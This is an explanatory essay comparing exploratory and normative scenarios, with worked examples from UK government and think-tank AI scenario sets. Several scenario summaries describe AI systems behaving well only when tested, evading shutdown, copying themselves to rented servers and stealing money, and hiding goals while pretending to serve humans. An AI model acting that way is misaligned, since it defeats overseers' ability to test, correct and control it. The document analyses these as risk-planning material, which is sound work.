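# Exploratory and Normative Scenarios: How Each Shapes AI Safety Priorities

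## What exploratory and normative scenarios are

A scenario is a detailed description of a possible future and, usually, of the path to it. Governments, companies and research groups write scenarios when they face decisions whose results are too far off to forecast with confidence. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, use them to argue about which dangers deserve attention now.

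Scenarios come in three main kinds. A predictive scenario gives the author's best guess of what will happen. An exploratory scenario describes what could happen, usually as one of a contrasting set with no probabilities attached. A normative scenario starts from a goal and describes how to reach it. All three look much alike, with dates, events, governments and laboratories, so a reader can easily mistake one for another and criticize the author for not doing something the author wasn't trying to do.

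Specialists have classified scenarios in many ways. Crawford, in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, searched the literature up to March 2019 and found 51 publications that contained a typology, eight of which offered an original scheme for general use. Hughes (2011), in *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, compared thirteen typologies and found no consensus on which to use, though many authors distinguished between possible, probable and preferable futures.

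### Three questions about the future

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer, Dreborg and colleagues, 2006) provides a useful scheme for classifying AI scenarios. It sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a given target. Each question has two versions, which makes six types.

Predictive scenarios are either forecasts, which describe the most likely course of events, or what-if scenarios, which describe what will happen if a specified event occurs. Börjeson and colleagues count predictions as scenarios because so many practitioners do, though they note that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who did much to popularise the scenario method in the 1960s, would not have.

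Exploratory scenarios (Börjeson and colleagues write "explorative") can be external or strategic. An external scenario covers only forces that its user cannot influence, so the user can test plans against it. A strategic scenario also includes the user's own actions and their possible consequences.

Normative scenarios are either preserving or transforming. A preserving scenario is used to look for a way to meet a target by adjusting and improving present arrangements. A transforming scenario is used when those arrangements themselves prevent the target from being met. One transforming approach is backcasting, which involves choosing a desired end state and working backward to the steps it requires.

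Suppose a charitable foundation wants to know who will check the most capable AI systems for danger in 2035. It could ask this question in any of the six forms.

| Kind | Type | The foundation's question |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | Who will most likely do the checking in 2035? |
| Predictive | What-if | Who will do it if a serious AI accident happens in 2028? |
| Exploratory | External | What could wars, elections and markets do to AI testing by 2035? |
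| Exploratory | Strategic | What could happen if the foundation pays to train 500 inspectors? |
| Normative | Preserving | How can independent inspectors come to check every leading system under today's mostly voluntary arrangements? |
| Normative | Transforming | How can they come to do so if those arrangements have to go? |

The resulting texts would differ a good deal. A predictive author might write that by 2035 developers' own AI systems will do nearly all the testing, small government teams will review the results, and there is a one-in-four chance that any outside inspector will have the power to stop a release. A reader can ask how the author reached that estimate, and in 2035 anyone can check what happened.

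An exploratory author would describe several futures. In one, a run of accidents has pushed governments to license inspectors, who cannot keep up with the work. In another, the leading countries distrust each other too much to admit outsiders, and each tests in secret. In a third, perhaps, insurers do the checking because courts hold developers liable for damage. The author assigns no probabilities to these futures, and none has to come true. The right criticism of such a set is that it leaves something out, such as a world in which testing goes on everywhere but no longer works because AI systems recognise the tests and behave well during them.

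The backcaster starts from an end state and works backward. In this one, set in 2035, no company releases a leading system until an inspector it neither chose nor paid has cleared it. For that to happen, inspectors need the legal power to block a release by about 2033. Legislators are very unlikely to grant that power unless the tests produce results a court would accept, so those tests have to exist by 2031. Developing them takes skilled people with access to unreleased systems, and training those people has to start in 2027. Each of these is a precondition, something that must hold before the world can reach the end state. The backcaster does not claim that any of this is likely. Someone who disagrees can argue that the end state is not worth having, that a precondition is missing, or that one of the steps is impossible.

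The prediction puts the chance of having an inspector with the power to stop a release at one in four, while the backcast requires such an inspector. Someone could consistently believe both and conclude that the foundation has a lot of work to do.

### Values and direction are separate choices

An earlier typology, which van Notten and colleagues published in 2003, separates whether a scenario includes values from whether it works forward or backward. The three questions can make these seem linked, as if exploratory scenarios always worked forward without values and normative ones always worked backward with them. *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development* (Kok, van Vliet and colleagues, 2011) describes the typology as having fourteen aspects. One is whether the scenario includes norms (descriptive or normative), and another is its vantage point (exploring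 forward or casting back).

Between 1990 and 1994, as South Africa moved from apartheid to democracy, a former Shell planner named Adam Kahane led politicians, activists, academics and business people through the Mont Fleur scenarios, an exercise on what might happen in the country between 1992 and 2002. The participants worked forward from the present, and they had to argue from facts and logic and leave their political positions aside. Three of their four stories ended in political or economic failure. The fourth, "Flight of the Flamingos", ended in an inclusive settlement and slow, lasting growth, and was clearly the one the group preferred. Hughes sees this as a different way of doing normative work, in which the participants looked for a successful outcome without presupposing one and learned as much from the bad paths as from the good one.

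An author can also work backward from a future that nobody wants, such as an AI catastrophe in 2035, and ask what must have gone wrong first. Choosing that starting point still involves a value judgement, which is why Kok and colleagues call backcasting inherently normative while allowing that its futures may be undesirable. So the choice of direction and the choice to express a preference are separate, but not fully independent. A forward-looking author may or may not express a preference, but one who works backward has nearly always chosen the end state because it seems good or bad.

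Crawford reports wide agreement that norms enter every scenario, even descriptive ones, at least implicitly, since somebody has to decide which uncertainties to explore. Börjeson and colleagues, however, call a scenario normative only when a goal determines its ending.

Crawford found four typologies that use "normative" in four different ways. One pair of authors uses it to mean openly taking account of the observer's own concerns. Another pair uses it to refer to how actively an organisation involves itself in the scenario. Van Notten and colleagues apply it to scenarios of probable as well as preferred futures, and Börjeson and colleagues reserve it for the route to a target. An AI paper with "normative scenarios" in its abstract may therefore contain no route to a target. If its author describes only an attractive end state, the result is a vision, which is where a backcaster would start.

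### Where the two approaches came from

Both approaches developed after the Second World War, among people with very different amounts of control over what they studied. The RAND Corporation, founded in 1946 to do research for the US Air Force, studied an adversary that its client could not control. Its researchers ran war games and role plays to see how a crisis might unfold. Herman Kahn, its best-known strategist, borrowed the word "scenario" from the film industry. In France, Gaston Berger founded a centre in 1957 for what became known as *la prospective*, and the French government was soon using its methods in national planning. The government had real power over France's future. According to Hughes, the French planners therefore put less weight on reacting to outside events and looked for the points where intervening would change the outcome.

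This difference in users' positions partly explains why AI scenarios vary so much. A small charity and a national government can read the same external scenario, but only the government can treat a treaty as one of its own options.

The terms "exploratory" and "normative" forecasting date from the 1960s. *Technological forecasting in perspective* (Jantsch, 1967), a report for the OECD, treated the two as distinct activities. Jantsch's example of normative forecasting, as described in *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014), was the Apollo programme, in which the goal of a Moon landing came first and set the direction for the technology. The terms were soon familiar enough for Roberts (1969) to offer a critical appraisal of both kinds of forecasting in *Exploratory and normative technological forecasting*.

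The most famous use of exploratory scenarios was at Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s, managers across the oil industry were planning investments as if decades of low, stable prices would continue. Pierre Wack's team at Shell combined figures on reserves and demand with role plays of the main oil-producing and oil-consuming parties. In 1972 the team showed senior managers that no country had both large reserves and a motive to pump them as fast as importers would need. The scenarios gave managers another way to picture the market, and signs to watch for.

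The modern normative scenario came out of energy policy. In *Energy Strategy*, Lovins (1976) compared two American futures over fifty years. The "hard path" of large coal and nuclear plants was "essentially an extrapolation of the recent past". The "soft path", built on efficiency and renewable energy, broke with past practice to reach long-term goals. The United States was then using about 75 quads of energy a year (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units), and most official projections for 2000 ran from 130 to 170. Lovins's soft path reached about 95 in 2000 and declined slowly after that.

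John Robinson gave backcasting its name in *Energy backcasting* (1982). With this method, planners set policy goals and then work out how to meet them. Robinson argued for it on the grounds that forecasts tend to reproduce present trends. A forecaster who projects past growth in demand also assumes that the policies behind it will continue, then presents the result as neutral. Lovins had found federal agencies doing this. As late as 1972, their demand forecasts ignored both energy conservation and the effect of higher prices on consumption. Planners who build for such a forecast help to make it come true. Hughes quotes Robinson's remedy, which was to shift attention from likelihood to "feasibility and choice". *Integrated Backcasting* (Wilson et al., 2006) similarly describes analysis in which people choose to solve current problems instead of looking only for solutions that current trends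 allow. In *Futures under glass* (1990), Robinson proposed using the method well beyond energy, for changes over 20 to 100 years.

Lovins's numbers for energy demand held up rather well. In 2012 RMI, the institute that Lovins co-founded, reported that the country was using half the energy it would have needed at 1975 levels of productivity, close to the soft-path graph. RMI has an interest in saying so, and it concedes in the same passage that the country still relied on fossil fuels, so the switch to renewables did not match the graph. Lovins offered the soft path as a choice, so it would be a mistake to score it as a forecast. He argued that the country had to choose soon because commitments to the hard path could close off the alternative.

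### Predictions under another name

Much of the AI writing that readers take as exploratory is prediction. It typically presents a single storyline with dated events, which the author roughly expects to happen. Some authors say so up front, and *AI 2027* presents its storyline as a best guess. But because the word "scenario" sounds tentative, readers often take such a text to describe only what could happen. What-if scenarios cause similar confusion. The sentence "If AI systems automate AI research by 2028, then the following will happen" is conditional, but everything after the comma is a forecast.

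Even a careful study can slide from describing what could happen to describing what people expect. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked news consumers, technology developers and content creators in the European Union to write stories of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news environment within five years. They analysed 119 responses. They cite the typology of Börjeson and colleagues, place their work in the explorative category, and say that scenario writing is not prediction. Yet they also describe the study as capturing people's "expectations", and they compare the impacts that each group expected. Their instructions do not support that reading, because they asked for harms only, told participants to be creative as well as plausible, and promised a bonus for the best stories. If a participant wrote about faked videos, we can infer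 that the danger was easy to imagine and made a good story, but we can't tell whether the participant thought it likely.

Wack's work at Shell was also strongly predictive. The team told managers that a squeeze on oil supply was virtually certain unless the importing countries cut consumption together. Hughes argues that the team could be so confident because it was studying one market over a short period, with known technology and players whose motives it could treat as fixed. Hardly any of that is true of AI in 2035, so anyone who writes about it with Shell's certainty has much more to justify.

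Someone setting safety priorities can infer different things from an omission, depending on the type of scenario. If a predictive scenario leaves out AI-assisted bioterrorism, readers may infer that its author thinks it unlikely. They can't infer this from an exploratory set, because the authors may just not have had room for it. A backcast tends to include only dangers that could block a step toward the goal, so it can leave out severe risks that don't.

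### A short test

Mander and colleagues (2008), reviewing British energy scenarios, first asked whether each one was developed by working backward from a chosen future or looking ahead from the present. This is a good first question, but the order in which a scenario is told doesn't answer it, because an author can work backward and then publish the result as a story running from today to 2040. Börjeson and colleagues point out that one document can also contain several kinds of scenario, so a reader may need to ask these questions of each part separately.

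1. If a step in the middle turned out to be implausible, what would the author change? An author who would find another step and keep the ending has written a normative scenario. If the ending would have to move, the scenario is predictive or exploratory.
2. If the date arrives and events have gone differently, was the author wrong? If so, the scenario is predictive, whatever the title page calls it. Phrases such as "by default" and "we expect" are strong hints.
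3. Are there other futures beside this one that the author takes just as seriously? An exploratory author can point to them. A lone future with no goal behind it is nearly always a prediction.

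## Building a set of exploratory AI scenarios

Thousands of futures are possible, but readers will tolerate only about five exploratory scenarios. Most of the work in building a set is deciding which futures to leave out, and those decisions affect which dangers readers have in mind afterwards.

The UK Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, explained in some detail how it built its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which makes them a good worked example. It wrote the five scenarios quickly, with help from over 70 experts, to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and published a revised set in June 2026.

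### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

Through desk research and workshops, the team listed 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI systems would learn to improve themselves and how much conflict there would be in the world. It grouped these into five "critical uncertainties", factors that are both highly important and highly uncertain: what AI systems can do, who owns and has access to them, how safe they are, how much people use them, and how well countries cooperate. The team put important factors that seemed fairly certain into the background of every scenario. For instance, it was confident that the leading models would keep improving for a few years.

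*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from safety-critical industries, says that scenario analysis offers no guidance on how to choose or combine driving forces. The axes therefore depend heavily on who takes part.

For each of the five critical uncertainties, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On access, for example, either big technology companies run most of the models, or start-ups and open-source developers have a much larger share. This gave 32 possible combinations. The team removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help pick five that were diverse and interesting enough. The team wrote each of these up as a story, restoring detail lost by reducing each uncertainty to two outcomes.

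Because that vote selects scenarios for diversity and interest, it is likely to leave out a dangerous future that is dull or that differs from another in only one fatal respect.

### How the consistency check works

The team cut the 32 combinations to 13 using general morphological analysis, which tests whether the values of different factors can coexist. The analyst lists the factors, gives each a few possible values, and compares the values two at a time. If two values can't coexist, the analyst removes every combination that contains both. With five factors of two values each, there are 40 pairs to judge, so the method doesn't save effort over reading the 32 combinations one by one, but people find it much easier to argue about a pair than about a whole scenario. With nine such factors it does save effort, since there are 144 pairs and 512 combinations.

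A small example has three factors: whether AI progress is slow or fast, whether few or many developers have leading models, and whether cooperation between countries is weak or strong. An analyst might reject two pairs. The first is fast progress with many developers, because only a few companies can afford the computing power. The second is many developers with strong cooperation, because governments can't enforce shared rules on models that anyone can download.

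| Progress | Developers | Cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Few | Weak | Keep |
| Slow | Few | Strong | Keep |
| Slow | Many | Weak | Keep |
| Slow | Many | Strong | Reject (many developers, strong cooperation) |
| Fast | Few | Weak | Keep |
| Fast | Few | Strong | Keep |
| Fast | Many | Weak | Reject (fast progress, many developers) |
| Fast | Many | Strong | Reject (both reasons) |

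Five combinations remain, but neither rejection was logically necessary. Fast progress and many developers could go together if somebody found a much cheaper way to train AI systems. Rejecting that pair in effect gives it a probability of zero, even though exploratory scenarios are supposed to carry no probabilities. The British team kept the pair in its 2023 scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI", in which developers release highly capable open-source models and a mix of accidents and misuse does serious harm. A team with firmer views about the cost of computing would have rejected that scenario before anyone could vote on it.

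Some analysts grade the pairs instead of passing or failing them. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of how human civilisation might one day look to distant astronomers, scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and rejected anything below 2. A language model supplied arguments about the pairs, and people made the decisions. Grading lets a critic see which pairs only just failed and ask what the set would look like with a lower cut-off.

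### The 2026 update

The Government Office for Science developed *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) with the AI Security Institute and the government's technology department. They kept the 2023 framework, rewrote the evidence behind it, and settled on six critical uncertainties, each on a scale from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. The team seems to have revised the old scenarios instead of repeating the whole elimination, since an annex matches each new scenario to its nearest predecessor.

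The scores are relative to what is plausible for 2030. A 1 on capability still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and a 5 on security still leaves some malicious use.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation | Main risks in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Fake media around elections; hijacked AI agents; dependence on AI companions |
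| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Automated cyberattacks; misuse of scientific abilities; rogue systems that evade shutdown |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Countries secretly breaking safety standards; spread of dangerous systems; loss of human skills |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Mass unemployment; two dominant US companies; serious misuse; fading human influence over decisions |
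| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | An AI system with hidden goals in control of critical systems; arms race; accidental escalation to war |

The 2023 scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which had the top score on both capability and access, has largely disappeared. The office merged it into Take-Off, in which the main developers have stopped releasing open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). In the new set, the only scenario with access above 3 has the lowest capability score. Yet the same report estimates that the current gap between closed models and equivalent open-weight ones is about three months. A world in which anyone can download an extremely capable system therefore seems well worth a scenario, and a biosecurity official who read only the 2026 set could easily miss it.

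### Three choices that affect salience

Salience is how readily a risk comes to mind and gets attention, not how likely or severe it is. Three of the office's decisions changed salience considerably.

In 2023, the effect of AI on jobs was part of the axis on use. For 2026, Government Office for Science staff gave it its own axis, to separate how widely people use AI from what happens to their work. The distinction is sensible because adoption is high in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but most workers gain in the first while a great many lose their jobs in the second. The new axis also gives jobs a headed section and a separate score in every scenario. Alignment, human control, interpretability (how well researchers can understand a system's inner workings) and malicious use share a single score. A minister who skims the charts will therefore see job displacement as one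 of six scores, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, as only one of four topics sharing a score.

The office also renamed the "Safety" axis "Security", saying only that some of the new titles were clearer. (The AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute the year before.) The axis now includes malicious use, which was under "use" in 2023. Its definition no longer includes bias, although in 2023 the office had named bias as one of three areas where government could act with little regret. The standard for alignment also changed, from reflecting widely accepted social values to acting as a system's operators intend.

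Putting misuse and misalignment on one scale makes the score hard to interpret. Take-Off gets a 1 because its leading system has goals of its own, even though the leading systems are robust to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Transformation Economy gets a 4 because its systems mostly do what they are told, although serious misuse continues. Someone deciding whether to fund research on jailbreaks or on hidden goals would have to rely on the stories rather than the scores.

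The office left out any new UK government policy so that officials could test their own policies against the scenarios. Börjeson and colleagues call scenarios of this kind external. The office admits it is implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030. In 2023 it also excluded any largely benign future, because most of its experts thought that reaching one would take government action. It added the Augmented Growth scenario in 2026 to give a more balanced picture.

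As a result, the scenarios show every danger as large as it might become if Britain did nothing, which is useful for testing policies but misleading as a forecast. They also leave almost no room for harms the British government might itself cause, through a badly designed rule or through surveillance. Keeping one government out of the story is also hard. In Augmented Growth, for example, the EU and the Five Eyes countries, which include the UK, agree on safety standards.

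### Leaving out likelihoods

The office gives no likelihood for any of its scenarios, and there is a reasonable case for leaving them out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction, compares planning for AI with planning for defence. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on the odds, even if they think it unlikely. They look for situations that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. Debating precise probabilities can distract them from this, and they can be tempted to plan only for futures that seem both probable and comfortable. A forecast is also little help in working out what any particular decision would change.

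There is also a more technical reason not to assign probabilities to the scenarios. The office expects the real future to contain elements of each scenario, or to pass from one to another, and probabilities for overlapping futures can't sensibly be made to add up to 100 per cent. Any scenario detailed enough to be useful is also almost certain to be wrong somewhere.

On the other side, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop on the subject, says that analysts who can't compare scenarios by probability struggle to use them to choose between safety measures, set limits on acceptable risk or weigh one policy against another. Suppose a measure would help only in Take-Off. Whether it deserves a tenth of the budget depends a good deal on whether the chance of something like Take-Off is one in three or one in three hundred, and analysts can't determine that from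 the scenarios alone.

Readers may also infer probabilities by counting the scenarios. The 2026 set has two scenarios with slow progress, two with continued progress and one with a take-off, which would give 40, 40 and 20 per cent. The authors did not keep their own expectations out either. One of their key findings is that the market for the most advanced AI will probably stay highly concentrated up to 2030, which counts against Open Frontier, the scenario where many companies and countries compete at the top.

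Leaving out probabilities does little harm when scenarios are used to test a plan, because officials can find out where the plan fails without knowing how likely each scenario is. To divide up a budget, they also need some sense of the odds. One reasonable compromise is to leave the scenarios without probabilities and ask forecasters about the axes, such as how likely AI systems are to outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2030. Forecasts like that can be checked if someone defines the test in advance.

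### The Centre for Future Generations' set

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a similar process to develop the five scenarios in *The future of AI*, and finished its main work on them in April 2025. It consulted 20 experts and excluded people with direct ties to the industry, whereas the reviewers and advisers on the 2026 British set included people from Google DeepMind and IBM.

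The Centre's team listed 25 factors and cut them to nine, keeping the factors as causally independent as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question. For example, can AI agents make AI research at least three times faster? Does anyone know how to keep AI systems aligned once humans can no longer judge their work? Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, signed a binding agreement that restricts the most dangerous development? Nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team excluded sets containing certain pairs or triples of answers until it could group the remaining sets into about ten types.

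Centre for Future Generations researchers gave very different kinds of reasons for some of these rejections. One was almost purely logical, since an American company can't be a year ahead of every competitor while being less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Another was a political judgement. The team ruled out an AI arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would not see enough at stake without such research. It also left out scenarios in which powerful open-weight models do not lead to large-scale misuse, because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted to limit the number of scenarios. It did not think such scenarios unlikely. This choice is defensible, but someone who reads only the finished stories might conclude that powerful open models nearly always lead to disaster.

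The published set has five scenarios with two endings each, which differ mainly in how fast capabilities grow and whether one actor or many control them:

- In Plateau, progress stalls. It ends either in a fairly happy period of cheap, useful AI or in a wave of cyberattacks after hackers strip the safeguards from an open model.
- In Big AI, five American companies come to dominate. In the worse ending, they have enough leverage to threaten the EU with the loss of their services.
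- In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before anyone stops it. The scare leads either to an international licensing system or to a shaky pause.
- In Arms Race, the United States and China end up in a war over Taiwan or in a tense balance of power.
- In Take-Off, AI systems automate their own development. Humanity either prospers or loses control to systems that only pretended to serve it.

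The two teams disagreed about whether to include job loss as a factor. The Centre dropped it because it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are. The British office included it, even though it lists capability, security and adoption as influences on displacement and its own glossary defines axes as independent of each other. By that strict standard, the Centre was right. But the office was writing for the whole of government, including departments that will have to deal with unemployment whatever causes it. An axis can be worth including because somebody needs to plan for it, as long as the scenario builders remember that it changes with the others.

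The Centre also dropped the question of whether people will come to see AI systems as conscious, because it seemed to matter mainly for the chances of a treaty. The set is therefore of little use to anyone concerned about the welfare of AI systems.

### Generating futures by role-play

In both of these sets, the authors vary the level of rivalry between countries, whereas in a role-play exercise the players create it. In one such game, *Intelligence Rising*, two teams usually play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort without knowing what the others will do, and it can keep some of its choices secret. A facilitator then works out the results. Teams gather money and military, cyber and diplomatic power as they move toward what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that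 changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams often spied on each other and stole research. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when they did, defections were common. Taiwan often came up but rarely decided the outcome.

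A consistency check on pairs of outcomes can show that an arms race and weak cooperation fit together. Role-play can add details that the check misses, such as how a small lead in cyber power tempts a losing team into sabotage in the last turn. How often an event occurs across games is much weaker evidence, because it depends heavily on the rules. For example, military and cyber power both count toward winning, and dice usually decide whether the final AI system is safe. If several teams finish together, each rolls separately, and one failure is enough for a bad ending. If each team has an 80 per cent chance of safety, the chance that all are safe is 64 per cent for two teams and 51 per cent for three. The designers may well be right that a crowded finish is dangerous, but it is dangerous in the game because they wrote the rules that way.

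Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other limits in their preprint, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). The facilitators had helped design the game and co-wrote the study, and they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from groups already interested in AI strategy. Many were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, and being comfortable in a role did not guarantee that they played it accurately. An author who borrows a Chinese decision from such a game should first have someone who knows Chinese politics review it.

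### Checking a finished set

Some faults in a scenario set come from how it was built, so a reader can find them without knowing anything about the future. One such fault is a risk that no axis can express. A reader can check for this by taking a list of risks that somebody else drew up and asking which score each one would change. For example, a government might use perfectly obedient AI systems to suppress its opponents. In the 2026 British set, these systems would do well on most of the security axis because they act as their operators intend. The access score would show that few people control the technology, but not what they do with it. The 2023 wording, which referred to widely accepted social values, made this risk easier to notice.

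Yes-or-no factors also miss harms that fall below their thresholds. The Centre defined large-scale misuse as causing over a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a shift of more than 3 per cent in an election result, so a long run of smaller attacks would not change its answer.

Severe misalignment may also appear only in the most extreme scenario, so that anyone who doubts that scenario can dismiss the danger too. The quickest check is to compare each scenario's capability score with its safety or security score. In 2023, two of the Government Office for Science's scenarios were at the top of the capability scale, with safety scores of 1 and 4. In 2026, only one is at the top, with a score of 1, and both scenarios in the middle score 4 or 5. None of the 2026 scenarios combines roughly human-level AI with poor security. This gap is strange because the Office's own staff write,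 in an annex to the same report, that human-level capabilities will probably arrive before reliable ways to align them.

Open Frontier partly fills that gap. In this scenario AI progress has slowed, but operators sometimes lose control of systems that go on to gather resources and evade shutdown. The Centre's rules made such a scenario less likely, because its team treated alignment as a lesser concern wherever AI had not automated AI research. But users sometimes drop scenarios from a set. When the UK health department adapted the British scenarios, it assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. With Open Frontier gone, rogue AI appeared only in the most extreme of the three.

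Finally, readers may treat a middle scenario as the forecast. Experiments would have to measure how often this happens, but some designs clearly encourage it. The 2026 report sorts its scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off, and "continued" sounds like what will happen if nothing unusual does. Readers who treat that scenario as the forecast will expect AI to match most people at most cognitive tasks and alignment to have mostly worked out. Authors can reduce the risk by using an even number of capability levels and by naming scenarios for their events instead of their distance from the trend. Adding a scenario that scores 3 for capability and 1 or 2 for security would also help the British set.

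## How exploratory scenarios change people's judgement

Finding out how a set of scenarios changes people's judgement requires an experiment, and few researchers have run one. Crawford (2021), in *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, searched thirteen libraries and databases for empirical work on scenario planning and bias. Only 16 of the 748 documents she found qualified. The experiments cover topics such as freight, company earnings and world population, so applying them to AI scenarios means reasoning by analogy.

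### Confidence is not the same as certainty

Advocates of scenario planning often recommend it as a cure for overconfidence. Two well-known experiments tested this and seem to contradict each other.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, had MBA students forecast quantities related to issues they had chosen, such as profit margin or market share, and put a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, the students widened their ranges, which suggests they had become less sure. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 students one, two or no scenarios about matters such as the murder rate in Chicago, then asked for forecasts over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and students who read two conflicting scenarios were as confident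 as those who read one.

Part of the disagreement is about what the researchers measured. Suppose someone forecasts a world population of 9.5 billion in 2050 and gives a range of 8 to 11 billion. The width of the range reflects their uncertainty, while their confidence is how strongly they believe in the 9.5. A person who reads a story about changing birth rates could easily widen the range and also feel more confident in the forecast, because they now have a reason for it. Kuhn and Sniezek measured both and found that all their scenarios raised confidence, but the effect on the ranges depended on which scenarios the students had read.

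That isn't the whole explanation, because the ranges also moved in different directions. Crawford compares the two experiments in detail:

| | Schoemaker | Kuhn and Sniezek |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Issues the students chose | Broad social trends |
| Time ahead | 1 to 5 years | 10 to 50 years |
| Scenarios | Mostly the students' own, written over a week | Single paragraphs, read in under 45 minutes |
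| Comparison group without scenarios | No | Yes |
| Ranges after one scenario | Wider | Narrower |
| Ranges after a high and a low scenario | Narrower | Wider |

Schoemaker thought that students who had to write scripts for extreme outcomes stopped believing in those outcomes and so narrowed their ranges. Kuhn and Sniezek's students knew little that they could check the paragraphs against, and may have used the high and low stories as the ends of the range. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most. Schoemaker's design also lacked a comparison group, which is a weakness because students who spent another week thinking about their forecasts might have widened their ranges without any scenarios.

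People who feel better informed after using a set of AI scenarios therefore shouldn't assume that their forecasts have improved. Crawford describes an earlier experiment by Schnaars and Topol in which people who used several scenarios forecast no more accurately than others and were just as surprised when their forecasts were wrong.

Showing people an opposing scenario, a popular safeguard, can backfire. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which some people worked out the implications of a single scenario, while others had also seen one that took the opposite view. Those who had seen both made more extreme forecasts in the direction of the original scenario and were more confident in them, although the second scenario should have made no difference because the two described separate possible worlds. In another experiment, people who had to set production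 levels did worse when they also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario. They tended to concentrate on whichever one fitted the latest sales figure and discount the other. A reader who already expects rapid AI progress could likewise take the fast scenario in a pair as support and treat the slow one as a formality.

### Judgement follows the assigned scenario

Most of these experiments used students, but *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied company executives, government planners and other specialists at three American transport bodies: a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency. Each body was considering investments for the next thirty years and told the experts it would use their views in its planning.

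A few days before the workshops at the state department and the port, each expert said whether the host should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of professions in each group. On the morning of the workshop, each group discussed its scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. The experts then answered the original questions again. In the afternoon, they heard about all the scenarios and answered a third time.

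At the port, the experts changed 198 of their 285 judgements during the workshop, either the recommendation or their confidence in it. The changes cancelled out, so average confidence was 0.811 before they saw any scenario and 0.814 at the end of the day, on a scale where 0.5 is a pure guess and 1 is certainty. At the state department, the experts changed 189 of 343 judgements, again with no clear overall shift in confidence.

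After the morning session, port experts who changed their minds about an investment tended to move towards what their group had concluded about it in its scenario. When the group had found the investment useful, 63 per cent of changes were in its favour, compared with 47 per cent across all investments. When the group had found it wasteful, 69 per cent of changes went against it, compared with 53 per cent overall. The questions were about what the port should actually do, but each expert's scenario was assigned by chance, so some experts would have given different advice if they had drawn a different scenario.

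These findings have some innocent explanations. An expert may learn something true about a railway by imagining it in an unfamiliar world. The experts whose judgements the researchers tracked also cast the votes that classed investments as useful or wasteful, so some agreement between the votes and the judgements is unsurprising. And without a control group, we don't know how many experts would have changed their answers anyway. But if a ministry gives the British Take-Off scenario to one team and Slow Burn to another, then asks both which safety research it should fund, it should expect part of their disagreement to come from having been given different scenarios.

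Experts who had started out certain changed about 36 per cent of their judgements after the morning session, while the others changed more than two-thirds. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the confident experts may have dismissed a scenario that didn't fit their view of the future, or that they had no room left on the scale to become more confident. If the first explanation is right, an AI scenario will mostly influence people who haven't made up their minds, and one commissioned to unsettle a confident minister will need very thorough arguments.

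In the federal workshop, 27 experts chose between strategies that ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for a type of infrastructure and deciding later. They chose specific projects 65 per cent of the time before seeing the scenarios and 50 per cent afterwards, while one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12 to 23 per cent. Seeing several futures seems to make people value keeping their options open. This is a sensible reaction to uncertainty, but it could be the wrong one if an AI safety measure has to start early to be useful.

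### Building scenarios and reading them

Scenario planning seems to reduce framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a safety test that catches nine out of ten dangerous AI systems sounds better than one that misses one in ten. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, though the students rated their own decisions.

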